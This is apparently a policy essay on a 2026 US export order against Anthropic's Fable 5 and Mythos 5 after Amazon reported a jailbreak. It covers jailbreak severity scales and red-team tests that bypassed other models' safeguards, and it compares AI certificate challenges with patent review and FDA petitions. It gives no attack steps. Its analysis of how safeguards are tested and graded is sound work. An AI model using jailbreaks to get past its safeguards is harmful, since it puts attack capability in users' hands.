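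The government's own testers seem to have been closer to Anthropic's view. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and a later, improved version. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This makes the order harder to explain, but it does not prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

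Anthropic trained the improved classifier to get the models back online. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fix disrupts legitimate work. The extra false alarms were probably justified if the government was right about the danger, but if the jailbreak unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic argued, the company made its product worse for programmers and gained almost no safety.

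A later comparison raises doubts about whether the government treated developers equally. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, but the testers got past those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model. Anthropic had changed its classifier before the test, so the results are weak evidence about Fable 5's safeguards in June. An administration official had also told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Weak safeguards matter less on a weaker model, but only a test of all the models against one standard could show whether the difference in capability was large enough to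 justify the different treatment.

### The case against the six design choices

Most of the choices that a challenge procedure has to settle had no rule behind them in June 2026.

| Choice | What happened | Rule beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Large companies called senior officials | None |
| On what grounds | A jailbreak posed a national security risk | A legal test for exports, but none for the severity of a jailbreak |
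| With what evidence | An unpublished report | None |
| Before whom | The Commerce Secretary | Export law gave his department the power, with no neutral panel |
| What happens meanwhile | Both models went offline | None |
| What the decision can change | Foreign access, and in practice all access | A licence requirement, with no stated criteria for lifting it |

There was no rule on who could bring a challenge, so access to officials decided who got a hearing. Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, which few independent researchers could do. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak had been public since 9 June, but the government took no visible action until Amazon called. Judging by the public descriptions, AISI's work went at least as far as Amazon's finding.

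Amazon also had several interests in the outcome. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report that Mowshowitz quotes. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service and develops competing models. A shutdown would cost it money as an investor and cloud seller but might help it as a rival developer, so these interests do not suggest a single motive. Accounts differ on whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative. A White House official told WIRED that the company found the flaw in regular testing, whereas an anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked for the test. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. A formal procedure could have required Amazon to disclose its interests and say who, if anyone, had requested the test.

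Nobody had settled how much evidence was enough or whether the developer should see it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised these questions in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the department's concern and a chance to remedy it, and whether other models still in public use had the same capability. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide.

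Lutnick's department both investigated and judged the case. Kessler told the House committee that a letter of this type does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. A court might have provided a neutral judge. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

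The order was in effect a very broad interim measure. It covered Mythos 5, although the complaint was about Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had itself chosen who could use Mythos 5. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK lost access overnight. As worded, the order also shut out AISI, one of the few bodies able to check how serious the jailbreak was.

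The best defence of the order is its speed. Fable 5 was available to a very large number of people, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, a careful hearing would have let attackers use it for weeks. Even Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case, though mainly for practical political reasons. But the need to act quickly does not explain why the restriction lasted until 30 June, since a comparison with other models could have started on the first day.

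Lutnick withdrew the controls without deciding whether Amazon had been right. He based the withdrawal on the bureau's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording is equally consistent with a dangerous flaw that Anthropic had repaired and a harmless one that the department had misunderstood, so the next developer to face such a report cannot learn from it which kind of jailbreak justifies a shutdown.

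### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
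- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

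Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes it more dangerous. The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down. It protects less against lenient scoring at the start, because someone still has to judge each axis, and a zero for capability gain decides the result by itself.

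Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, around the time it became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe. If one found it today, the gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it. As SecurityBrief New Zealand points out, the same behaviour gets a different grade depending on the date. A challenge would therefore need a rule on which date counts. A jailbreak could be serious when a researcher reports it and trivial by the time a panel decides, because other companies have released better models in between.

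The scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5 without settling it. Both sides would have known that they disagreed mainly about one axis, capability gain, which an experiment could measure. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was a fair test, Amazon's finding involved no capability gain and was CJS-0. If the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, the gain was large and the level could have been high or critical.

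Anthropic thus led the drafting of the scale that grades findings against its own models, and the most decisive axis matches the argument it had used in its defence. This does not make the axis wrong. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, came out four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria, and it also treats jailbreaks as less dangerous when the capabilities they unlock are already available. The paper's other axes are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how many people could obtain or reproduce it, and whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task.

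The two proposals differ more on who grades the jailbreaks. Anthropic would use its scale to decide how it responds to those that researchers send it, including through a new reporting programme. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The comparison with weaker models would then have been made by these two bodies rather than by the company that stood to gain from it.

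In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System used for ordinary software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. The Forum represents leading AI developers, so these companies are still writing the standard for rating jailbreaks found in their own models.

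## What do patent review statistics show about a formal challenge procedure?

Amazon took its complaint about Fable 5 to officials who had no rules for hearing it. US patent law has had detailed rules for a similar situation since 2012. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants it after dealing only with the applicant. If the examiner missed an older document that describes the same invention, an outsider can ask the office to cancel the patent through inter partes review (IPR). *Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) Statistics Updates* (Israel, Kim and Repko, 2025) counts 17,536 IPR petitions up to July 2025. The office made reviews much harder to obtain that year, so the statistics also give some evidence of what happens when a gatekeeper filters challenges strictly.

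### How an inter partes review works

Congress created inter partes review (IPR) in the America Invents Act of 2011. Anyone except the patent's owner may file a petition, and the petitioner does not have to show that the patent has caused harm. A petitioner must normally wait until nine months after the grant, because a related procedure, post-grant review, covers the first nine months and allows a wider range of arguments. A company that the owner has sued for infringement must file within a year of receiving the complaint. Each petition must also name the real parties in interest, meaning the people or companies that the petitioner is acting for or that are funding the petition.

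By law, a petitioner can argue only that the invention was not new or that it would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, and must rely on older patents and printed publications as evidence. A petitioner cannot seek cancellation on the grounds that the patent is too vague or that the applicant lied to the examiner. In practice, the petitioner goes through the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls, and matches each part to passages in the older documents.

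The owner has three months to reply. The office then has up to three months to decide whether to open a full review, a step called institution. It can open one only if the petitioner shows a "reasonable likelihood" of winning on at least one claim. Even when a petition meets this threshold, the director can refuse to open a review for other reasons, for example because a court will soon decide the same question. Lawyers call this a discretionary denial. The losing side ordinarily cannot appeal the decision on institution.

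If the review goes ahead, three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's own tribunal, conduct a trial. Each side can question the other's experts, the owner can propose narrower claims, and the judges usually hold a hearing. The challenger has to prove that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable, whereas a court would require clear and convincing evidence. The judges have a year to issue a final written decision, or 18 months if there is good cause. The process normally takes about a year and a half from the petition.

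The loser can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, although not every challenger qualifies, and the office cancels the losing claims only after any appeal is over. A final written decision also triggers estoppel, which bars the challenger, its real parties in interest and others closely tied to it from using arguments that they raised, or reasonably could have raised, in the review. Estoppel does not affect unrelated challengers, and it does not apply if the office refused to open a review. It also has gaps. The patent office's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (Federal Register, 2025) quotes a federal court's complaint about "repetitive challenges based on slightly rebranded evidence". Some companies lost a review in which they relied on a document describing a product, then relied on the product itself in court. An AI certifier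 could face the same problem if a challenger lost with one jailbreak and came back with a reworded version.

A full review costs each side roughly as much as the lightest AI audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* reproduces figures from a 2023 survey of patent lawyers. For electrical and computer patents, the median cost was $150,000 up to filing the petition, $350,000 through the hearing and $500,000 through an appeal. Only 22 to 28 lawyers answered for each stage, so the figures are approximate. Six in ten thought that filing and defending cost about the same, and the rest put filing at a median of 77% of the cost of defending. C4IP, a group that argues for patent owners, points out that only the challenger chooses whether and when to spend this money.

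### How many petitions succeed

Until 2024 the USPTO opened a review for about two-thirds of the petitions it decided. The figures in the table come from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) and, for fiscal 2025, from its *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). A fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year. The counts include post-grant reviews, which made up 5% of filings in fiscal 2025 and 10% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

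| Fiscal year | Reviews opened | Reviews refused | Institution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | 620 | 619 | 50% |
| 2026 (to June) | 314 | 509 | 38% |

The rate for all of fiscal 2026 was about 40%, according to Unified Patents' *Reports*. Unified Patents files many challenges itself, but it attributes this figure to the patent office.

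The fall since 2024 came from discretionary refusals rather than weaker petitions. In the nine months to June 2026, 407 of the 509 refusals were discretionary. Among petitions that passed the discretionary stage or drew no discretionary objections from the patent owner, the office opened a review 75% of the time, up from 66% in fiscal 2025.

Either side can still win after a review opens. The next table shows how petitions ended, based on the 2025 roundup and USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026).

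| How the petition ended | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review refused | 644 | 458 |
| Settled | 368 | 111 |
| Dismissed, or owner conceded | 71 | 62 |
| Final decision: all claims at issue unpatentable | 250 | 149 |
| Final decision: some claims unpatentable | 75 | 46 |
| Final decision: no claims unpatentable | 62 | 49 |
| **Total** | **1,470** | **875** |

In the more recent period, the judges reached a final decision on 244 of the 875 petitions. The challenger won on every challenged claim in 149 of these (61%), on some claims in 46, and on none in 49, which means the challenger won at least one claim in 80% of the decisions. But the 149 complete wins are only 17% of all 875 petitions. Lobbyists for challengers or patent owners could therefore cite an accurate success rate that suits their side, depending on whether they count all petitions or only those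 decided, and whether they count partial wins.

These refusals and final decisions mostly concern different petitions. A refusal comes about six months after filing, but a final decision in January 2026 usually ended a review opened around January 2025, before the office tightened its practice. The 61% therefore cannot show whether strict filtering let through better cases.

These percentages don't measure how often examiners make mistakes either. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year and received 1,433 petitions in fiscal 2025. Few companies would spend $350,000 on a challenge unless they had found a good older document and the patent stood in their way. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patents are invalid. Challengers study them all and challenge 50, of which 40 are invalid. If the judges decide every case correctly, they cancel 80% of the challenged patents, although 90% of all the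 patents are valid. The other 60 invalid patents stay in force because nobody challenged them.

Challengers also choose targets for reasons unrelated to whether a patent is valid. Israel and colleagues compared 20 of the most frequent filers of patent lawsuits with a group of universities and related bodies. The frequent filers faced about 7 petitions per 100 lawsuits, compared with 83 for the universities. The gap is much smaller per patent (33% of the frequent filers' patents were challenged, against 42% of the universities'), because the frequent filers sue many companies over the same patents. Still, 13 of the 20 faced no petition. Their lawsuits ended in less than a year on average, and many defendants probably found it cheaper to settle than to pay for a review.

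As with patents, the outcomes of challenges to AI safety certificates would not show how often a certifier is wrong. A certifier may lose four out of five challenges and still be right about nearly all of its certificates, and a careless certifier may never be challenged. Estimating a certifier's error rate would require re-examining a random sample of all its certificates, including those that no outsider had any reason to contest.

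### What happened when the office restricted access

For most of IPR's history, the patent judges themselves decided whether to open a review. In February 2025 the office's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew 2022 guidance that had limited discretionary denials. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026), she began deciding on discretionary denials herself the following month, using a longer list of factors that included the patent owner's "settled expectations". Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2025) explains that the office could refuse a review because the patent was more than about six years old, and that the great majority of challenged patents were well past that age. *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges* (Carrano, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes how,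 on 20 October 2025, the new director, John Squires, took over decisions on the merits as well.

The effect was fast. In June 2025 the office issued discretionary denials for about 60% of petitions. Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026* reports that the office opened reviews for only 24%, 20% and 27% of the petitions it decided in July, August and September. Congress had not changed the statute, and courts did little to intervene. Harness IP's *Post-Grant Challenges at the USPTO* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit's decision in *In re Motorola Solutions* insulated the director's discretion from judicial oversight. The right to file a petition was much less useful once one official could refuse most petitions for reasons other than their merits.

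Monthly petitions then fell by 63%, from about 119 in fiscal 2025 (1,433 in total) to about 44 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (395 in total). Challengers filed 15 IPR petitions in April 2026, compared with 131 in January 2025.

By September 2026 the director was issuing discretionary denials for only 15% of petitions. In *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, a memorandum to the patent judges, Squires and Duffy (2026) take the change as a sign that parties have adapted to the office's policy, which Squires had set out in a precedential decision in May. They may be right, but the denial rate can also fall without the director becoming any more open to petitions. If 100 companies want to file and the director would turn away 60 of them, the denial rate is 60% when they all file. If 53 of those 60 give up in advance, the director receives 47 petitions and refuses 7, so the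 denial rate is 15%. In both cases, only 40 companies get past the director.

The office seems to have relaxed its practice somewhat. In June 2026 it publicised *Tesla v. Bulletproof Property Management*, a decision explaining why it had declined to issue discretionary denials for seven petitions. The patents were too young for settled expectations, the examiner had effectively overlooked some of the older documents, the related court case had no trial date, and Tesla had agreed not to repeat its arguments there. Harness IP calls the decision the clearest guide challengers have had since the surge in denials began. IPR filings then rose from 57 petitions in the second quarter of 2026 to 98 in the third. Better guidance may explain part of the fall in denials, but the published statistics cannot separate its effect from that of companies choosing not to file.

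Some of those companies may have had strong cases. A discretionary denial often depends on the age of the patent or the date of a trial, so a company with excellent evidence against a ten-year-old patent had as much reason to give up as one with poor evidence. An AI certifier that wanted to deter weak challenges would do better to set a clear threshold for evidence than to use such factors. The age factor would be particularly harmful, since an old model certificate is more likely to be out of date than a new one.

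Some challengers used ex parte reexamination instead. In this older procedure, anyone can ask an examiner to look at a patent again in light of patents or publications they submit. The office has three months to decide whether the request raises a substantial new question, and after that only the examiner and the patent owner take part. Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* notes that reexamination has no statutory schedule like IPR's, so a court that pauses a lawsuit to await the result can end up waiting much longer.

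Reexamination requests made up for only part of the drop in IPR petitions. Unified Patents counted 1,094 filings of all types in the first nine months of 2026, down from 1,502 a year earlier. Based on its percentages, IPR petitions fell by about 750 while reexamination requests rose by about 370. The extra requests also strained the unit that handles them. Pending cases rose from 627 in January 2025 to 1,367 in July 2026, while the number of active examiners fell from about 70 in 2023 and 2024 to 52. The median wait for a first decision was 68 days for requests filed in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 42 days between 2015 and 2024.

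In April 2026 the office also began to let owners file up to 30 pages of objections before it decides whether to order a reexamination. It had refused 5.6% of requests before the change. Afterward it refused 14.8% when the owner objected and 14.0% when the owner did not. The office evidently became stricter, but the objections seem to have made little difference. Owners may have objected mainly to strong requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that a right of early reply is useless.

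The restrictions probably had at least one benefit, which was a shorter wait for inventors appealing an examiner's rejection of their application. The judges who conduct reviews also hear these appeals, and the average wait fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over 9 months in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Fewer reviews presumably freed some of the judges' time, though the office changed other things in the same period. An AI certifier would face the same trade-off between hearing challenges and assessing new models if the same staff did both.

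### Who decides whether to open a review

Under the memorandum, Squires gave part of his power back to patent judges from 16 November 2026. The director still decides whether to refuse a petition on discretionary grounds, but a panel of judges decides whether the remaining petitions meet the threshold on the merits. If that panel opens a review, a new panel takes over the case.

The memorandum also explains why he had taken over these decisions a year earlier. He thought that an official whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms should be accountable for them. He also wanted to remove a perception that judges who open reviews create work for themselves, though the memorandum calls that perception unfounded. After making more than 325 decisions involving the merits with the judges' help, he concluded that they were good at this work. (He also praises a programme that passes lessons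 from reviews to examiners.)

Separate panels are worth copying, because a judge who has written that a challenger is likely to win may find it awkward to conclude later that the challenger was wrong. Splitting decisions between the director and the judges is more debatable. Judges with technical training decide the technical questions, and the director, an accountable official, decides policy, but the director's part of the process shut out most challengers in 2025. For this reason, Unified Patents expected no real change in institution rates from the new arrangement.

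### Repeated petitions and the proposed limit

Patent owners' main complaint is that winning once does not end the matter. The USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study Simplified Inter Partes Review (IPR) Analysis Addendum* (2025) found that 54.4% of all IPR petitions up to September 2024 were "one of multiple petitions" against the same patent. The USPTO has used this number to argue for new limits, but it is easy to misread. Sterne Kessler's *Multiple AIA Petitions* points out that the count includes the first petition against a patent if anyone later files another, even someone unconnected to the first petitioner. Only 35.3% of petitions were the second or later against the same patent.

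Kit Crumbley of the law firm Bracewell (2025) objected that the office had counted petitions, while an owner wants to know the odds for a patent. In the office's data, 45.6% of petitions were the only one against their patent and 19.1% were the first of several. Counting only these petitions counts each patent once, so about 30% of challenged patents (19.1 out of 64.7) faced more than one petition.

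Repeat challenges to the same patent also became less common after 2017, when the Board set out factors for refusing follow-up petitions. The share of petitions that were one of several against the same patent fell from 60.7% in fiscal years 2012–2017 to 49.7% in fiscal years 2018–2024. Part of this fall may be because recently challenged patents have had less time to attract a second petition.

In October 2025 the office proposed a much stricter rule, which has four main parts:

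- A petitioner would have to give up arguing in any other forum that the patent is old or obvious.
- The office would refuse a review if a claim had already survived a challenge in court, at the International Trade Commission (a federal agency that can block infringing imports) or at the patent office, whoever had brought it.
- It would refuse a review if another tribunal would probably decide first.
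- The director could make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, such as an earlier challenge in bad faith, but newly found documents and new expert testimony would not count.

The office supports the proposal with a calculation. If 70% of experienced practitioners would uphold a patent, it has a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review but only a 49% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7). By the same reasoning, an AI certificate with a 95% chance of surviving each challenge would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

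The calculation treats each review as an independent draw. A second panel that sees the same documents and can read the first panel's reasons will probably agree with it more often than chance would suggest. If the second challenger has found a better document, the patent's defeat may be a correction rather than bad luck. The calculation therefore supports a bar on repeated evidence much better than it supports a bar on new evidence.

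The proposal drew 11,442 comments. In August 2026 the White House was reviewing the final version, according to *USPTO's PTAB Rulemaking Signals a Major Shift in IPR Practice* (National Law Review, 2026). *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* (Law360) reported that White House officials held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents. The rule was still not final in mid-October, when the Innovation Alliance, a coalition of patent-owning companies, urged the administration to finish it (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

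Supporters of the rule say that investors will not fund a product if a rival can keep challenging the patent behind it. The heaviest users of IPR are large technology companies. Samsung Electronics filed 525 petitions between 2019 and 2024, Apple 456 and Google 340, according to Israel and colleagues. A $350,000 review is a routine expense for such companies, but C4IP notes that it could be a year's budget for a company with one product. An older study that C4IP cites found that small entities had originally obtained 30% of challenged patents, compared with 16% of similar unchallenged patents.

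Challengers answer that most of them did not start the dispute. More than 80% of IPRs accompany a court case in which the petitioner also contests the patent, usually because the owner has sued. If the office refuses a review, the defendant must persuade a judge or jury, which is slower, costs more, and requires a higher standard of proof. A study commissioned by Unified Patents, which has an interest in the result, estimates that the recent denials will add $1.7 billion to litigation costs by 2030. Patent suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, and lawyers told Law360 that the new policies were a likely cause (*New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher*). But Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) shows that suits in the first quarter of 2026 were down 21.6% from a year earlier, while reviews were still hard to obtain, so the link is uncertain.

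Patent owners have good reason to object when a company keeps returning with similar documents, and stronger estoppel would deal with that. The proposed rule goes well beyond this, because it would deny inter partes review to a stranger with new evidence after someone else's poor challenge had failed. Under the same rule for AI, a certificate that had survived a challenge based on a clumsy jailbreak could not later be challenged with a skilled one.

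### Where the comparison with AI fails

A patent is a fixed text, and the judges compare it with documents older than the application, so a judge in 2026 can answer the same question an examiner faced in 2015. If their answers differ, one of them made a mistake. A model's certificate can be correct when issued and become wrong later, a problem IPR doesn't have to handle. Estoppel is also harder to justify for AI, because a challenger could not have raised an attack that did not yet exist.

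A patent, its examiner's file and older publications are normally public, so an outsider can prepare a complete IPR petition without the owner's help. But much of the evidence behind an AI model's certificate may be private. If an AI procedure used IPR's threshold without giving challengers access to that evidence, it would screen out many correct challenges along with the weak ones.

Eighteen months is shorter than many patent lawsuits, and it is reasonable for a right that lasts up to 20 years. It would be far too long for most AI models, because test results can go out of date within months, as the results of RAND's trial did.

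The other large difference is the challenger's financial incentive. A company facing an infringement suit may save millions by spending $350,000 on a review, which is why IPR attracts well-prepared challengers without public funding. A researcher who finds a flaw in a certified model usually has nothing comparable to gain from proving it. Among outsiders, rival developers have the clearest financial reason to challenge an AI certificate.

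## What do petitions to the US drug regulator show about challenges by competitors?

Makers of brand-name drugs have for decades contested their competitors' products by petitioning the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. They have the same kind of motive that a rival AI developer might have. Any "interested person" can file a citizen petition asking the agency to make, change or revoke a decision. Interested persons include patients, professors, competitors and investors who have bet that a company's shares will fall.

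A citizen petition has to name the action the FDA should take, give factual and legal grounds for it and describe any effects on the environment, according to Carrier and Wander's *Citizen Petitions* (2012). It can be just a few pages long, so filing one can cost far less than the $150,000 a patent challenger typically spends before filing. The FDA normally has to consider the merits of every petition, however weak, because the process has no institution stage like the one in patent review.

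People petition the FDA for two purposes. Some petitioners ask it to block or delay an application it has not yet decided, usually for a generic drug. Since 2007, a separate section of the law, 505(q), has governed these requests, which are known as 505(q) petitions. Other petitioners ask the agency to withdraw a drug already on sale or add warnings to its label, which is much closer to challenging an AI certificate after approval. Most of the research on abuse concerns petitions against generics. It is good evidence of how competitors behave when they can delay a rival, but weaker evidence of how a regulator treats complaints about its past approvals.

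### Petitions against generic drugs

A generic has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Since 1984, generic makers have been able to rely on the original company's trials, and mainly have to show that the body absorbs the two versions in the same way. Carrier and Wander cite estimates that a brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year after the first generic arrives. Once six or more generics are on sale, the price falls to about a quarter of the original.

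Delaying a generic drug is worth a great deal to the brand-name company. Carrier and Wander calculate that a petition by Biovail held up a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL for 133 days and cost consumers $600 million, or about $4.5 million a day. At that rate, a petition that is almost certain to fail can still be a good investment. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a petition with a one-in-ten chance of holding up a generic for 30 days. If the company receives even half of the extra money consumers pay, its expected extra revenue is nearly $7 million, whatever the FDA eventually decides.

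Brand-name companies filed 68% of the 258 drug petitions that Carrier and Wander found from 2001 to 2010. Generic companies filed 22%, and everyone else, including universities, doctors and hospitals, filed 10%. More than three-quarters of the brand-name companies' petitions targeted generics. The FDA denied 130 (81%) of the 161 petitions that had a clear result. Carrier and Wander could not find a response to another 81 petitions, and they left out 16 with mixed results.

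In a 2016 follow-up, also titled *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti looked only at 505(q) petitions and found 124 from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92% of the filers, and the FDA denied 100 of the 109 petitions it had decided (92%). The earlier study covered all kinds of drug petition, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the FDA denied 80% of brand-name companies' petitions against generics in that earlier period.

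The 92% also depends on how Carrier and Minniti classified partial grants. The FDA granted 23 of the 109 petitions in part, and they counted 17 of these as denials because the FDA had granted only a formality. For example, two companies asked the FDA to require extra tests from generic makers before they could sell copies of the eye drug Restasis. The FDA refused, but granted a request to disclose which test methods it would accept. Calling this a denial seems fair. Without the reclassification, the FDA denied 83 petitions (76%), granted 3 in full and granted 23 in part.

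The agency's own figures, with nothing reclassified, are similar. The table shows the sums of the yearly totals in FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

| Fiscal years | Denied | Granted | Granted in part | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 62 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 97 |
| 2013–2018 | 98 | 3 | 28 | 5 | 134 |
| 2019–2023 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 34 |
| **Total** | **189** | **10** | **58** | **8** | **265** |

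Even a successful petition may change little. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office, told the Senate in 2006 that when the agency granted a petition, it had often already adopted the proposed standard or was about to. Carrier and Wander describe a petition for generic versions of the drug Ditropan XL to be tested both with food and on an empty stomach. The FDA already expected generic makers to run both tests, but it took more than 14 months to respond.

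Some companies with an obvious commercial interest still raised valid concerns. In 2011 two drug makers asked the FDA to limit certain impurities in oxycodone, a painkiller, because the impurities might damage DNA. According to Carrier and Minniti, the agency agreed that applicants must either meet specific limits or submit toxicology studies. A ban on petitions from competitors would have excluded this one along with the frivolous ones.

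### How long petitions delayed approvals

By the FDA's count, petitions now delay almost no drug approvals. In fiscal 2023, the latest year covered in the agency's list of *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, the FDA received four 505(q) petitions and approved 841 applications of the types these petitions can target. No petition delayed any of those approvals. Earlier reports record a few delays. Carrier and Minniti count six petitions that delayed eight generics by 9 to 138 days from fiscal 2008 to 2015, and the FDA's list includes another delay, of 28 days, in fiscal 2016.

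The official figure for these delays is closer to a count of useful petitions than a measure of abuse. The law forbids the FDA to delay an approval because of a petition unless the delay is "necessary to protect the public health". Gaffney (2014), in *FDA Cracking Down on Attempts to Delay Entry of Generic Drugs*, describes the delays in the FDA's reports as cases in which the agency had found a delay necessary, so the petitioner had raised something worth investigating.

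Critics suspect that the FDA also informally delays generic approvals until it has answered petitions against them. Carrier and Minniti found six generics that the agency approved on the same day it denied a petition against them, and 17 more that it approved in the same month as the denial. The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara objected to the FDA's practice of holding back announcements of generic approvals until it had answered a petition, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Nixes Innovator Industry-Backed Changes To Citizen Petition Rule*. The matching dates don't prove that the approvals were late, because officials may have hurried to answer the petitions before approvals that were already coming. But an agency that expects a lawsuit from the brand-name company has a reason to deal with the objections first.

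### Attempts to stop petitions filed for delay

Congress created section 505(q) in 2007 to stop companies from using petitions to block generics. Besides the rule against delay, it introduced three measures:

- **A deadline.** The FDA must give a final answer within 180 days, which Congress shortened to 150 in 2012. The agency cannot extend this period, even with the petitioner's consent.
- **A certification.** Petitioners must certify that the petition is not frivolous, that it includes unfavourable information and that they did not intentionally delay filing it. They must also state when they learned of the problem and who is paying for the petition.
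- **A power to reject.** The FDA may deny a petition at any point if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

Carrier and Wander find that drug petitions rose from an average of 27 a year in the three years before the law to 34 a year in the three years after it. Petitions by brand-name companies against generics rose from about 9 a year to 16.

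After the 2007 law, companies also seem to have filed petitions closer to the generic's approval. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi, in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, collected 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic, and matched 158 of them to the date the FDA approved the generic. Before the law, 41% of the matched petitions came within 18 months of approval. Afterward, 56% did, and nearly a quarter of petitions came within the last six months, about as long as the FDA had to answer. This suggests that some companies planned around the new deadline. But Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi point out that the FDA could take years to answer a petition before 2007. If the generic had to wait for that answer, a petition filed at the last minute would appear in the data as an early one.

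Requiring petitioners to disclose who was paying them probably made little difference, since brand-name companies mostly filed under their own names. According to Pink Sheet, their trade association still asked the FDA to make certification easier, and the agency refused. Disclosure would matter more for AI if a rival developer paid a researcher or nonprofit to bring a challenge.

Gaffney reports that by late 2014 the FDA had never used its power to reject petitions filed for delay, because proving a case would take "substantial amounts of resources". The agency would have had to show both that the company's main purpose was delay and that the petition raised no valid issue. The *Ensuring Timely Access to Generics Act of 2025* (congress.wiki, 2025), a Senate bill from October 2025 that went to committee, would require only one of these conditions. This would let the FDA dismiss a petition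 that raised no valid issue without investigating the company's motives, which is sensible. But it would also let the agency dismiss a petition that raised a real danger because the company behind it wanted delay. An AI certifier with the same power could ignore a working jailbreak because a competitor had found it.

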